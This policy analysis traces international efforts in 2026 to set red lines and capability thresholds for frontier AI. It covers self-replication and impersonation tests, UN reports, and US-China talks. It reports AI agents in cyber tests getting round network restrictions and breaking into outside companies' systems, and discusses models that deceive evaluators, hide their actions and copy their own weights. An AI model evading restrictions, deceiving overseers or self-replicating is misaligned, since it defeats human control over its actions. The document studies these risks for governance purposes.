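The campaign held six workshops in five countries in six months, and reports that the same six risk areas came up independently in every one. That is encouraging, but "independently" is probably an overstatement. The same organisers ran or co-ran the events, the campaign had already published examples in those areas, and people who accept such an invitation are more likely than others to think that red lines are needed. The overlap with company frameworks and Chinese guidance is better evidence that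 the main hazards are uncontroversial, because the people who wrote those documents had other reasons for choosing the same hazards.

For manipulation, the London participants struggled to define how much influence is "material" and to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm, since effects differ between people and often appear late. Some argued that requiring quantified evidence could prevent any action at all. For self-improvement, they noted that companies already use AI to build better AI and that this is a continuous process, so any cut-off will look arbitrary. For weapons, they said an inspector might confirm that a human approved each strike but could hardly tell whether the human had considered the decision.

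Like the Beijing scientists, they also worried about models that deceive their evaluators, which current monitoring tools might not detect.

Political obstacles included lobbying, threats by companies to withdraw their services, and national security exemptions. Participants thought a universal red line on loss of control would require the United States and China to coordinate, and doubted that this was achievable in the current climate.

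The experts broadly agreed that governments should not wait for a universal treaty. They preferred to align rules gradually through existing coalitions, procurement contracts and national laws, and several wanted courts to apply existing weapons treaties to AI. There was also strong support for independent third-party evaluations before release. These views came only ten weeks after the call had set its deadline, and they suggest that even sympathetic experts thought a comprehensive agreement by the end of 2026 was unlikely. They did see summits as a promising place to launch thresholds for single, clearly defined issues.

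### Testing a line on self-replication

Self-replication is one of the easier red lines to define because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The OECD essay contrasts it with power seeking, where even a persuasive answer or a request for more computing power might count.

The essay's method of fixing two boundaries works reasonably well here. An agent that starts three copies of itself on its operator's servers to share a task, within a limit the operator has set, is clearly acceptable. An agent that sends its weights to an outside computer without permission and starts running there is clearly unacceptable. The grey area includes an agent that has general permission to rent computers and uses it to launch a copy nobody specifically requested. Requiring separate approval for each copy outside the operator's systems would settle most such cases.

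But the candidate red line also covers systems that "significantly" improve themselves, and the London objection about continuity applies to that part. It would be better to split the line in two and negotiate the part about copying first.

Evaluators can measure the capability before release by putting a model in a sealed test environment and instructing it to obtain money, rent a server, copy its weights there, start the copy and keep it running. If the model succeeds at each of these five steps 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole sequence in about 33% of attempts (0.8⁵). Its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts is about 98%. Whether the model counts as "capable" of replicating therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows and what success rate it requires.

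A red line on behaviour needs a test of propensity, which measures whether a model replicates without being told to. It is hard to prove that a model never does this. If it doesn't replicate in *n* independent trials, we can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*, so a thousand such trials put the rate below about 3 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials, each of them a long task. Even that would prove little about deliberate misuse, because attackers search for the rare prompt that works. The OECD essay makes this point about jailbreaks and concludes that statistical error bounds are insufficient.

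Verification is harder still, because an outside inspector would need access to the model, the test records and the developer's network logs to check that no copy had left. The London participants recommended that companies renting out computing power keep logs of large AI workloads, which could reveal a copy running elsewhere. They also warned that infrastructure is too varied for regulators to observe all of it, and that a capable model could persuade people to obtain resources for it. If anyone can download a model's weights, guarding them is pointless, and a regulator would have to rely on the capability test.

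### Testing a line on impersonation

The campaign's backers define a ban on impersonating humans in at least three ways. The call's version prohibits the use of systems that deceive users into thinking they are talking to a human without disclosing that they are AI. The OECD essay has one red line on use, which bars anyone from directing a system to imitate a person, and another on behaviour, which bars the system from ever claiming to be human or to have a physical presence.

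The call and the behavioural line cover different cases. If a user asks a chatbot to play a detective in a story, the chatbot may claim to be human without deceiving anyone. The call would allow this, but the behavioural line, read literally, would not. An actor who licenses a synthetic version of her own voice might break a ban on imitation but not a ban on deception. The most workable definition would probably forbid a system only from denying that it is AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. Evaluators would still need examples to distinguish a sincere question from one asked as part of a game.

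False claims to be human are much easier to measure than self-replication. A tester can ask a model whether it is human in thousands of ways, including after an operator has instructed it to use a human name and deny being AI. The conversations are short and harmless, so a developer could run 30,000 of them. If none contained a false claim, the rate would very likely be below 1 in 10,000. Even then, a service that receives a million sincere questions a day could give up to 100 false answers daily. A developer can show that violations are rare, but not that they never occur. The OECD essay gives a reason to expect some: language models learn largely by imitating human text.

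Outsiders can verify the behavioural line without the developer's cooperation. A regulator could test any public service as a customer, at any time and in any country. It couldn't test a modified model that a fraudster runs privately this way, so the line would need an ordinary law against deceptive use alongside it.

Governments could agree on an impersonation test fairly quickly and check compliance easily, but a single violation does limited damage. Unauthorised self-replication could be far more serious, but it is the red line outsiders are least able to check.

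### Objections and replies

It is fair to criticize the call as vague, and its backers do not really deny this. They reply that case studies will make it more precise over time. The two red lines above suggest this can work where there is a distinct act to look for. It is less convincing for persuasion, where no obvious point separates a good argument from an unacceptable one.

A precise line can be too rigid. It might become pointless as technology changes, or block something useful, and some London participants worried that broad bans on children's use of AI would restrict their freedom of expression. CeSIA answers that legislation should include a way to update the technical definitions, and cites the EU's Code of Practice as an example of such flexibility. This would help, but it would also let whoever makes the updates, and anyone who lobbies them, move the line.

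For verification, the campaign proposes an international technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. This is a weak comparison, because inspectors can count and weigh chemical stockpiles, while anyone can copy a model and leave the original in place. The campaign also cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which is a closer parallel but has no verification body. That treaty shows that states can agree on a prohibition before they know how to check compliance, but it doesn't show that they will later find a way.

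The OECD essay gives a stronger answer, which is that a regulator can demand proof of safety before anyone knows how to supply it, because the necessary level of safety depends on how much protection people need, not on what developers can currently do. But this answer makes the objection about innovation harder to dismiss, since strict enforcement would keep many current models off the market.

*AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the backers responded to this objection in the week of the launch. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society asked whether red lines would "stop innovation". The physicist Anthony Aguirre replied that unregulated development is not the same as progress, and that countries had cooperated to avoid the worst outcomes of nuclear technology. His reply is reasonable as a statement of values, but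 it doesn't estimate the cost, which depends on the red line. Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions would cost companies almost nothing, but requiring proof that a general-purpose model can never help with a weapon could cost them most of their business.

### The working group on safe and trusted AI

India organised its summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven themes, which it called "chakras". Each theme had a working group of governments, international organisations and experts to identify challenges and share best practices, according to *AI Impact Summit Working Group Meeting in Mumbai* (2026), a notice from NeGD, the Indian government's digital agency. These groups are the closest precedent so far for experts preparing material that a summit then adopts.

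Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the group on safe and trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. Its members were country representatives and international organisations. No companies took part, as Singh and Ravindran discuss in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast from the think tank Carnegie India.

The group met in Chennai on 11 December 2025, a week after the London session. Ravindran's research centre, CeRAI, hosted the meeting, and the programme, *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), describes two topics. One was a shared repository of AI safety resources, and the other was how countries of the Global South, mostly lower-income countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, could put AI governance principles into practice. Neither topic involved deciding how much risk is too much. Each had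 a closed roundtable for about 20 people in the room and others online. The public panels were to include speakers from Microsoft, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, so the industry could contribute from outside the group.

The group produced one output on each topic. The first, the Trusted AI Commons, is a repository of benchmarks, testing protocols and best practices, especially for places with little money or data. Ravindran said that the group did not secure enough funding to develop new tools, so the Commons will at first collect and publicise existing ones. The second, a guidance note on AI governance, lists issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves each country to decide how.

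Twenty-two countries endorsed the note. Ravindran thought almost none would have done so if it had been prescriptive. He also thought global prescriptions were a bad idea because countries have different concerns. He and his co-chairs had agreed from the start that regulation should not stifle AI adoption, and he recalled no disagreement about the substance of the products.

Ravindran rejects the criticism that the summit neglected safety. He estimates that more than 60% of its events dealt with safety and related matters, but that figure includes access to AI and cross-border collaboration, so it doesn't show how much attention severe risks received. His better argument is that in a country where AI could improve basic health care and education, discussion shouldn't begin with a tiny probability of extinction.

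India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, unveiled separate frontier AI commitments by companies during the summit week in New Delhi, according to LatestLY's *AISC, DGA Group Convene Industry Leaders to Address Frontier AI Safety*. Ravindran said the companies agreed to consider the Global South and to track and publish how people use their models. Two companies declined to sign. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the promises he described do not address thresholds or halting development.

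### What reached the declaration

In the "Secure and Trusted AI" section of the New Delhi declaration, the endorsing governments recognised the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note, describing both as voluntary.

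The final declaration mentions both of the working group's products in a single sentence, but it doesn't mention thresholds or red lines. The words "risk" and "safety" don't appear in it either, as CEPA's *AI Summitry* notes in a comparison with Bletchley. The campaign had suggested that states use this summit to turn the companies' Seoul commitments into shared risk thresholds, and had held a workshop in Delhi that week.

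The subject was already missing from the text before leaders met. Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft sent to EU delegations on 10 February, already has the section on secure and trusted AI in its final wording. The working group had been discussing the same two products in Chennai two months earlier. Anyone who wanted a threshold in the text needed to bring a proposal to the group by about December.

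The declaration attracted much wider support than the one in Paris. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed it. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that it came out a day later than expected. Initially, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). More countries joined afterwards, and the ministry's list has 90, along with the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

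The declaration had wide support, but critics called it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). In *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, criticised the theme of safe and trusted AI more specifically. It considered access to technical tools necessary but also wanted legal and institutional reform.

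Paris had no proposal for thresholds because nobody had a mandate to write one. New Delhi supports the idea that a mandate helps, since a group there had a chair, members, a defined task and a deadline, and its work went straight into the declaration. But its task did not include thresholds, and its chair believed that anything prescriptive would have lost nearly all its support. A group with a mandate to propose thresholds would face that problem, because a threshold is prescriptive by definition. It might have to accept far fewer than 90 signatures, or offer ministers several levels to choose from.

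On 20 February, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider told the summit that his government, India's successor as host, had not yet chosen a focus for Geneva and welcomed suggestions. Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, compared AI to engines, which countries govern through thousands of technical, legal and social norms instead of one instrument. He added that rules for aeroplanes are more uniform internationally than rules for cars, which people use locally. By that reasoning, the best candidates for a common limit are the dangers that cross borders most easily, such as an engineered pathogen or a self-replicating system, while countries could keep their own rules on matters such as chatbots that pose as people.

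## March to December 2026: incidents, the United Nations and the talks between Washington and Beijing

The New Delhi declaration set no limits on AI, and the next summit was sixteen months away. In March 2026, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, raised the possibility that a crisis could bring governments together sooner. It recommended drafting treaty frameworks in advance, including agreed red lines, so that governments could adopt them quickly if a crisis happened. Within four months, AI agents under test had broken into an outside company's systems, and governments had no agreed text of this kind.

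The subject was returning to the agenda even before that. When leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in Évian, France, in June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told them that countries needed an international forum to establish "globally accepted standards for testing", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). A few days earlier, the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company had taken them offline to comply. The government had acted at short notice, without a shared threshold and without giving its allies a say. President Macron welcomed the recognition that such models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist".

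### The UN panel and the first Global Dialogue

On 1 July, the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*. The General Assembly had appointed the panel's 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate from the Philippines. The report's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

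Several of the findings are directly relevant to thresholds. The panel called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. Existing safety tools often depend on the limited test data that companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel also found that the complexity of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. If that continued for the twelve months before the Geneva summit, agents would handle tasks roughly three to eight times as complex as in July 2026. A group that based a threshold on current models would probably have to revise it before ministers could adopt it.

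Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report hard to dismiss as the view of one camp. But a panel that waits for consensus will tend to report dangers late, and this panel itself concluded that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late.

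The panel made no policy recommendations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported that the panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and that the co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise their work on evidence. This is sensible for a body that needs the trust of governments with opposing views on regulation, but it means that the panel will not write the proposals that ministers promised in Seoul. In July, the panel was planning briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, but not the brief on red lines that the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* had suggested.

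The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 member states could take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, in which governments ranked capacity-building first and most other groups ranked safety first. One of the four thematic plenaries dealt with safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

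The Global Call's organisers had hoped this meeting would define a full set of red lines. Two days of plenaries were poorly suited to that, and no group had a mandate to prepare a draft. At a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some participants saw the meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and unclear about what would come next. The General Assembly gave the panel three years but has so far authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The panel's next annual report is due in time for that session, a month before the Geneva summit.

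### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang had proposed the organization a year earlier, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at the 2025 summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC). The tentative plan is to base it in Shanghai. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation, which suggests that limits on frontier AI will not be its main focus. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build alternative institutions for AI governance.

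The United States had assembled its own group in June, when 34 other countries joined it in a statement favouring a pro-growth approach to AI. India belongs to the related American initiative on technology supply chains and has stayed out of the Chinese organisation, according to The Tribune's opinion article *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The rivalry makes a shared threshold harder to negotiate in either group, because a text that starts in one will look partisan to members of the other.

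### The July incidents and the panel's brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of the AI company Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

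The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded by releasing its first thematic brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), uses "loss of control" for any situation where an AI system acts autonomously and people cannot "reliably" steer it, restrict it or shut it down.

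The Seoul ministers had referred to a model's capability or propensity to evade human oversight, which are properties of the model. The panel instead defined a situation, which also depends on the people and systems around the model. The same agent could be under control in a well-secured data centre but out of control in a poorly secured one. The panel's definition is more realistic but harder to test before release, because nobody can test every setting in which people will use the model.

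The word "reliably" also needs a measure, because anyone who used the definition as a threshold would have to decide how often, or for how long, control must fail. The July agents got round the limits OpenAI had set, so in a literal sense OpenAI could not reliably constrain them, but people did stop them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* presents the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control, which suggests the panel did not regard it as the severe outcome itself.

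Bengio named three conditions that could together cause people to lose control of an AI system: it has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and nothing in its surroundings stops it. All three were present in July. A capability threshold addresses only the second condition. Tests of a model's propensities would address the first, and rules on how developers isolate models during testing would address the third.

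The panel considered two explanations for what went wrong. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards fell behind capabilities. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. The panel took this second possibility seriously enough to say that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". If the first explanation is enough, governments could do a lot by setting security standards for test environments. If the second is also correct, a capable agent might plan around those standards, and the case for limiting capability is stronger.

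The brief does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen, so a government could not use it to set a risk threshold. It reviews practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but recommends none of them. Its most useful point for diplomats is that failures can cross borders and no single company or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. That is a good argument for sharing incident reports, even among governments that disagree about thresholds.

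### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the same day, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement by political leaders. The full text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). After citing systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, the leaders made three demands:

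- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

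The third demand concerned thresholds. Ministers had promised in Seoul to develop them, but heads of state and government signed this text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres endorsed it the same day, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026).

The list that the Finnish president's office published on 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, India and Japan are not on the list, though the signatories left the statement open for others to join. The United Arab Emirates is the only signatory among the countries that have hosted or will host a summit after Seoul.

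France is not on the list either, although Macron pressed for stronger controls at the General Assembly that week. He also argued publicly for an international AI organisation, according to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*.

The leaders did not name any capability, set a threshold for one, or say who would decide that a model had crossed it. The statement is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. "Explore creating" is also a weak commitment, because a government could honour it by commissioning a study.

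The first demand has a similar gap. The leaders wanted testing to be "mandatory" but addressed the demand to companies. Only governments can make testing mandatory for every company, and the leaders did not promise to legislate. Testing before deployment would also have done little to prevent the incident that prompted the statement, because the agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still training and testing them. A rule to prevent a repeat would have to cover how developers run such tests.

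The most original part of the statement is that crossing a threshold would trigger a meeting of states. Under most earlier proposals, a model that reaches a threshold needs more safeguards or has to stop. If states set the threshold for a meeting too low, they hold an unnecessary meeting, but no company loses a product. Governments that disagree about how much risk is acceptable could therefore still agree on when to talk.

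The meeting would have to happen quickly to be useful. Suppose states had adopted OpenAI's definition of a critical cyber capability as their threshold. If the company had notified them when it first suspected that its Astra model had reached that level, states would have had four weeks to meet before the release. If it had waited for confirmation, they would have had two days. States would need to specify how certain an evaluator must be that a model has reached the threshold, and the institution would need the power to call a meeting at short notice.

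Verification is the bigger difficulty. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI clusters and China has 15%, and neither country signed the statement. The signatories could build an institution and agree on tests, but the institution would have no right to inspect the models most likely to reach a threshold. Although the statement doesn't mention it, the signatories have some leverage through their own markets, since a developer that wants to sell in Germany or Canada must obey the law there.

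Campaigners responded to that omission. Replying for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) called in *Statement* for every country to bar from its market any company that cannot meet basic safety requirements. He also wanted licences before development and release, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself. The leaders had avoided red lines and enforceable duties of this kind. But such demanding terms would probably have attracted far fewer than 20 countries, and in the same week President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

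### The US-China dialogue and the incident channel

Meanwhile, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng spent about eight hours in talks in New York, where they discussed a mechanism for their countries to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune. President Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September and told his hosts that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

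The White House announced two results: a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. The next meeting in the dialogue was due by November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

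The Tribune's article takes this criticism further by comparing the channel with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Both sides then understood what a nuclear incident looked like, but there is no shared definition of an AI incident. The article concludes that without a threshold, nobody will know when to use the channel.

The channel could matter a great deal even without a definition, because either government can call whenever it fears a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials might well take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But without a definition, neither government has a duty to call. Each can stay silent when disclosure would be embarrassing, which is also when the other side most needs to know.

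A definition could start from any of three kinds of event:

- Effects in the other country, such as an AI agent breaking into computer systems there without a human order.
- A loss of control at home, such as a developer being unable to stop its agents, wherever they are operating.
- A new capability, such as a model that can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems by itself.

The July break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the first definition, because it did not involve a Chinese target. It might have met the second, depending on how reliably OpenAI could stop its agents. Astra would have met the third.

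The second and third definitions would give earlier warning, but they would require the notifying government to tell a rival about a weakness or a lead. Notification based on effects reveals less, because the other country may detect the intrusion anyway, so it is probably what the two governments could agree on first. But it would be of little use against a danger that does all its damage at once.

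Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that Washington and Beijing both have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both value AI for global competition. The Tribune's article warns that the two powers could settle between themselves what counts as an incident or a capability threshold and present the result to everyone else. It urges India to help shape those definitions before that happens.

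### The Paris Call and the British G20 presidency

Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company executives and researchers on 9 November, in Paris and by video link. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to a common framework for assessing and managing risks, with shared technical standards for comparing models. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and improve early warnings of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers would disclose known risks, support independent evaluation and develop ways to shut a model down when necessary.

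A common framework for comparing models would fill one of the main gaps in the earlier work on thresholds, since companies currently define and measure their levels differently. But comparing models would not settle which level is too high. The signatories also did not specify what would make a shutdown necessary. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French presidency's announcement has no timetable or sanctions.

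Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call. Only France had not already supported the September statement. The main advance was that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI also signed, which the September statement did not allow for because it was a text for political leaders. Bessent and the leaders of Japan and the United Kingdom took part in the meeting, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* does not list their countries among the signatories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

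The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of the UK AI Security Institute and planned to put AI at the forefront of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The G20 is an attractive forum because it includes the United States, China, India and the EU, and no group that backed thresholds in 2026 included both Washington and Beijing. The presidency would also let Britain shape an agenda for a full year, including the months before and after the Geneva summit. But G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block a threshold. Britain might have more success with shared testing methods or incident reports, which the two had already started to discuss.

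### The Shenzhen understanding

Before travelling to China for the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he wanted to use the bilateral dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share best practices for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to Mint. He added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences. Thresholds were not among these aims, but sharing testing practices would be a useful first step towards them, because two governments can hardly agree on a maximum score if they don't use comparable tests.

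Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes a third version, that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

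These versions would permit different things. The first, read literally, would prohibit an air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator, but the second would allow it if a single interception doesn't count as a major action. If a commander launched a large drone attack and the drones then chose their own targets, that would satisfy the third version, because a human was involved in the launch, but it would violate the first.

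The understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA. The leaders put other commitments in writing on the same trip. Trump, Xi and Russian president Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). However, these public descriptions come from the American side and do not include agreed wording.

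The closest precedent is from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement covers one rare decision that both militaries can identify. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it, covers far more decisions, some of which commanders make in seconds, and nobody has said which operations count as major. It also appears to require less of the human, because someone who approves a machine's recommendation without time to examine it is "involved" in the decision but has little control over it.

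Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. He also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that they should develop them before a disaster forces them to. The UN panel cannot develop these scenarios because its mandate covers only non-military AI.

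The Shenzhen understanding is still the closest Washington and Beijing came in 2026 to a joint red line, because it would rule out a use of AI regardless of its military benefit. Neither the September dialogue nor the incident channel prohibits anything. But the understanding has no published text, so other countries cannot join it, and a future US president could interpret it differently or deny that it applies.

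## Towards Geneva in June 2027: what a technical working group could deliver

In September 2026, leaders called for states to meet whenever an AI model crosses a capability threshold, but they did not define the thresholds. Governments could take up that work at the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. At the end of 2026, they had about six months to prepare.

### Plans for the summit

The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are prosperity and responsible use. OFCOM expects the summit's Delegate, Fabiola Gianotti, to shape its practical focus and "provide impetus for potential initiatives and outcomes". She is therefore a good first contact for anyone who wants thresholds on the agenda.

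The Swiss newspaper Blick reported in August that, to limit costs, there would be no meeting of heads of state and government. The budget is about 6 million francs, and the Swiss government wants the private sector to contribute. The summit could still include thresholds, since ministers promised them in Seoul, but leaders will not be in Geneva to overrule a reluctant ministry.

The Swiss government hopes the summit will produce concrete partnerships, targeted projects and joint roadmaps that outlast the event. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports that the summit will be held back-to-back with AI for Good, the ITU's annual conference on practical uses of AI. The official pre-events have already started. One, announced for 10 November in C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), was a conference on other countries' dependence on American and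 Chinese AI. OFCOM describes the pre-events as thematic meetings and open consultations, and does not mention a working group on thresholds.

### What the consultations asked for

Most participants in the early consultations wanted tools that would remain useful after the summit. Contributors to GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) proposed evaluation benchmarks, incident report formats, and protocols for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Many also wanted risk classifications that work across jurisdictions. The organisers advised against a universal treaty process and did not mention red lines or thresholds in any of their 15 recommendations. Some contributors thought the summit should start with outcomes that have broad support and leave divisive issues for later.

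In May, OFCOM co-hosted an online workshop with more than 65 participants. Global Network Initiative reported that the priority they raised most often was human rights. They also wanted working groups open to outsiders and a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timeline for each. OFCOM told them it wanted to give the summits more continuity without duplicating existing forums, which favours using existing bodies for any work on thresholds.

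Red lines came up explicitly at a meeting of 180 people in Geneva on 8 July, where Swiss officials previewed the summit. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that participants pressed for agreed red lines and for duties on developers to keep their systems controllable. In a separate session, participants wanted to base red lines on international human rights law and to prohibit or suspend uses of AI fundamentally incompatible with human dignity. They did not want policymakers to wait for scientific consensus.

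Only 19 of the 180 people represented governments, so the meeting is stronger evidence of demand from civil society than of official support. The participants in the session on red lines also had different dangers in mind from the Seoul ministers. For example, an excellent test of whether AI models help people make pathogens would do nothing about mass surveillance. The working group should say at the start which dangers it won't address, or it will disappoint many of the people who asked for red lines.

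### What the safety institutes learned from testing together

The international network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing to a standing technical body for this work. After meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found three published joint exercises, the latest from July 2025.

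| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | What they tested | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | 14 in the knowledge test |
| Multilingual safety, February 2025 | Singapore; Japan and Australia repeated one language each | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks | 10 |
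| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore; France and the Republic of Korea ran variations | One closed model and one open model | 156 tasks per language | 9 |
| Agents: cyber, July 2025 | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two open models | 119 hacking exercises | Not varied |

In the pilot, the institutes were more interested in learning how to test than in the scores, so they used tests that current models had probably already mastered. All three teams gave the same model the same tests and recorded the settings each had chosen, such as how much randomness to allow in the answers. They met weekly to compare their work, according to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

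The later exercises show several ways the same model can get different scores, including differences in how its answers are marked. The institutes used AI models as judges and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judge and the humans disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

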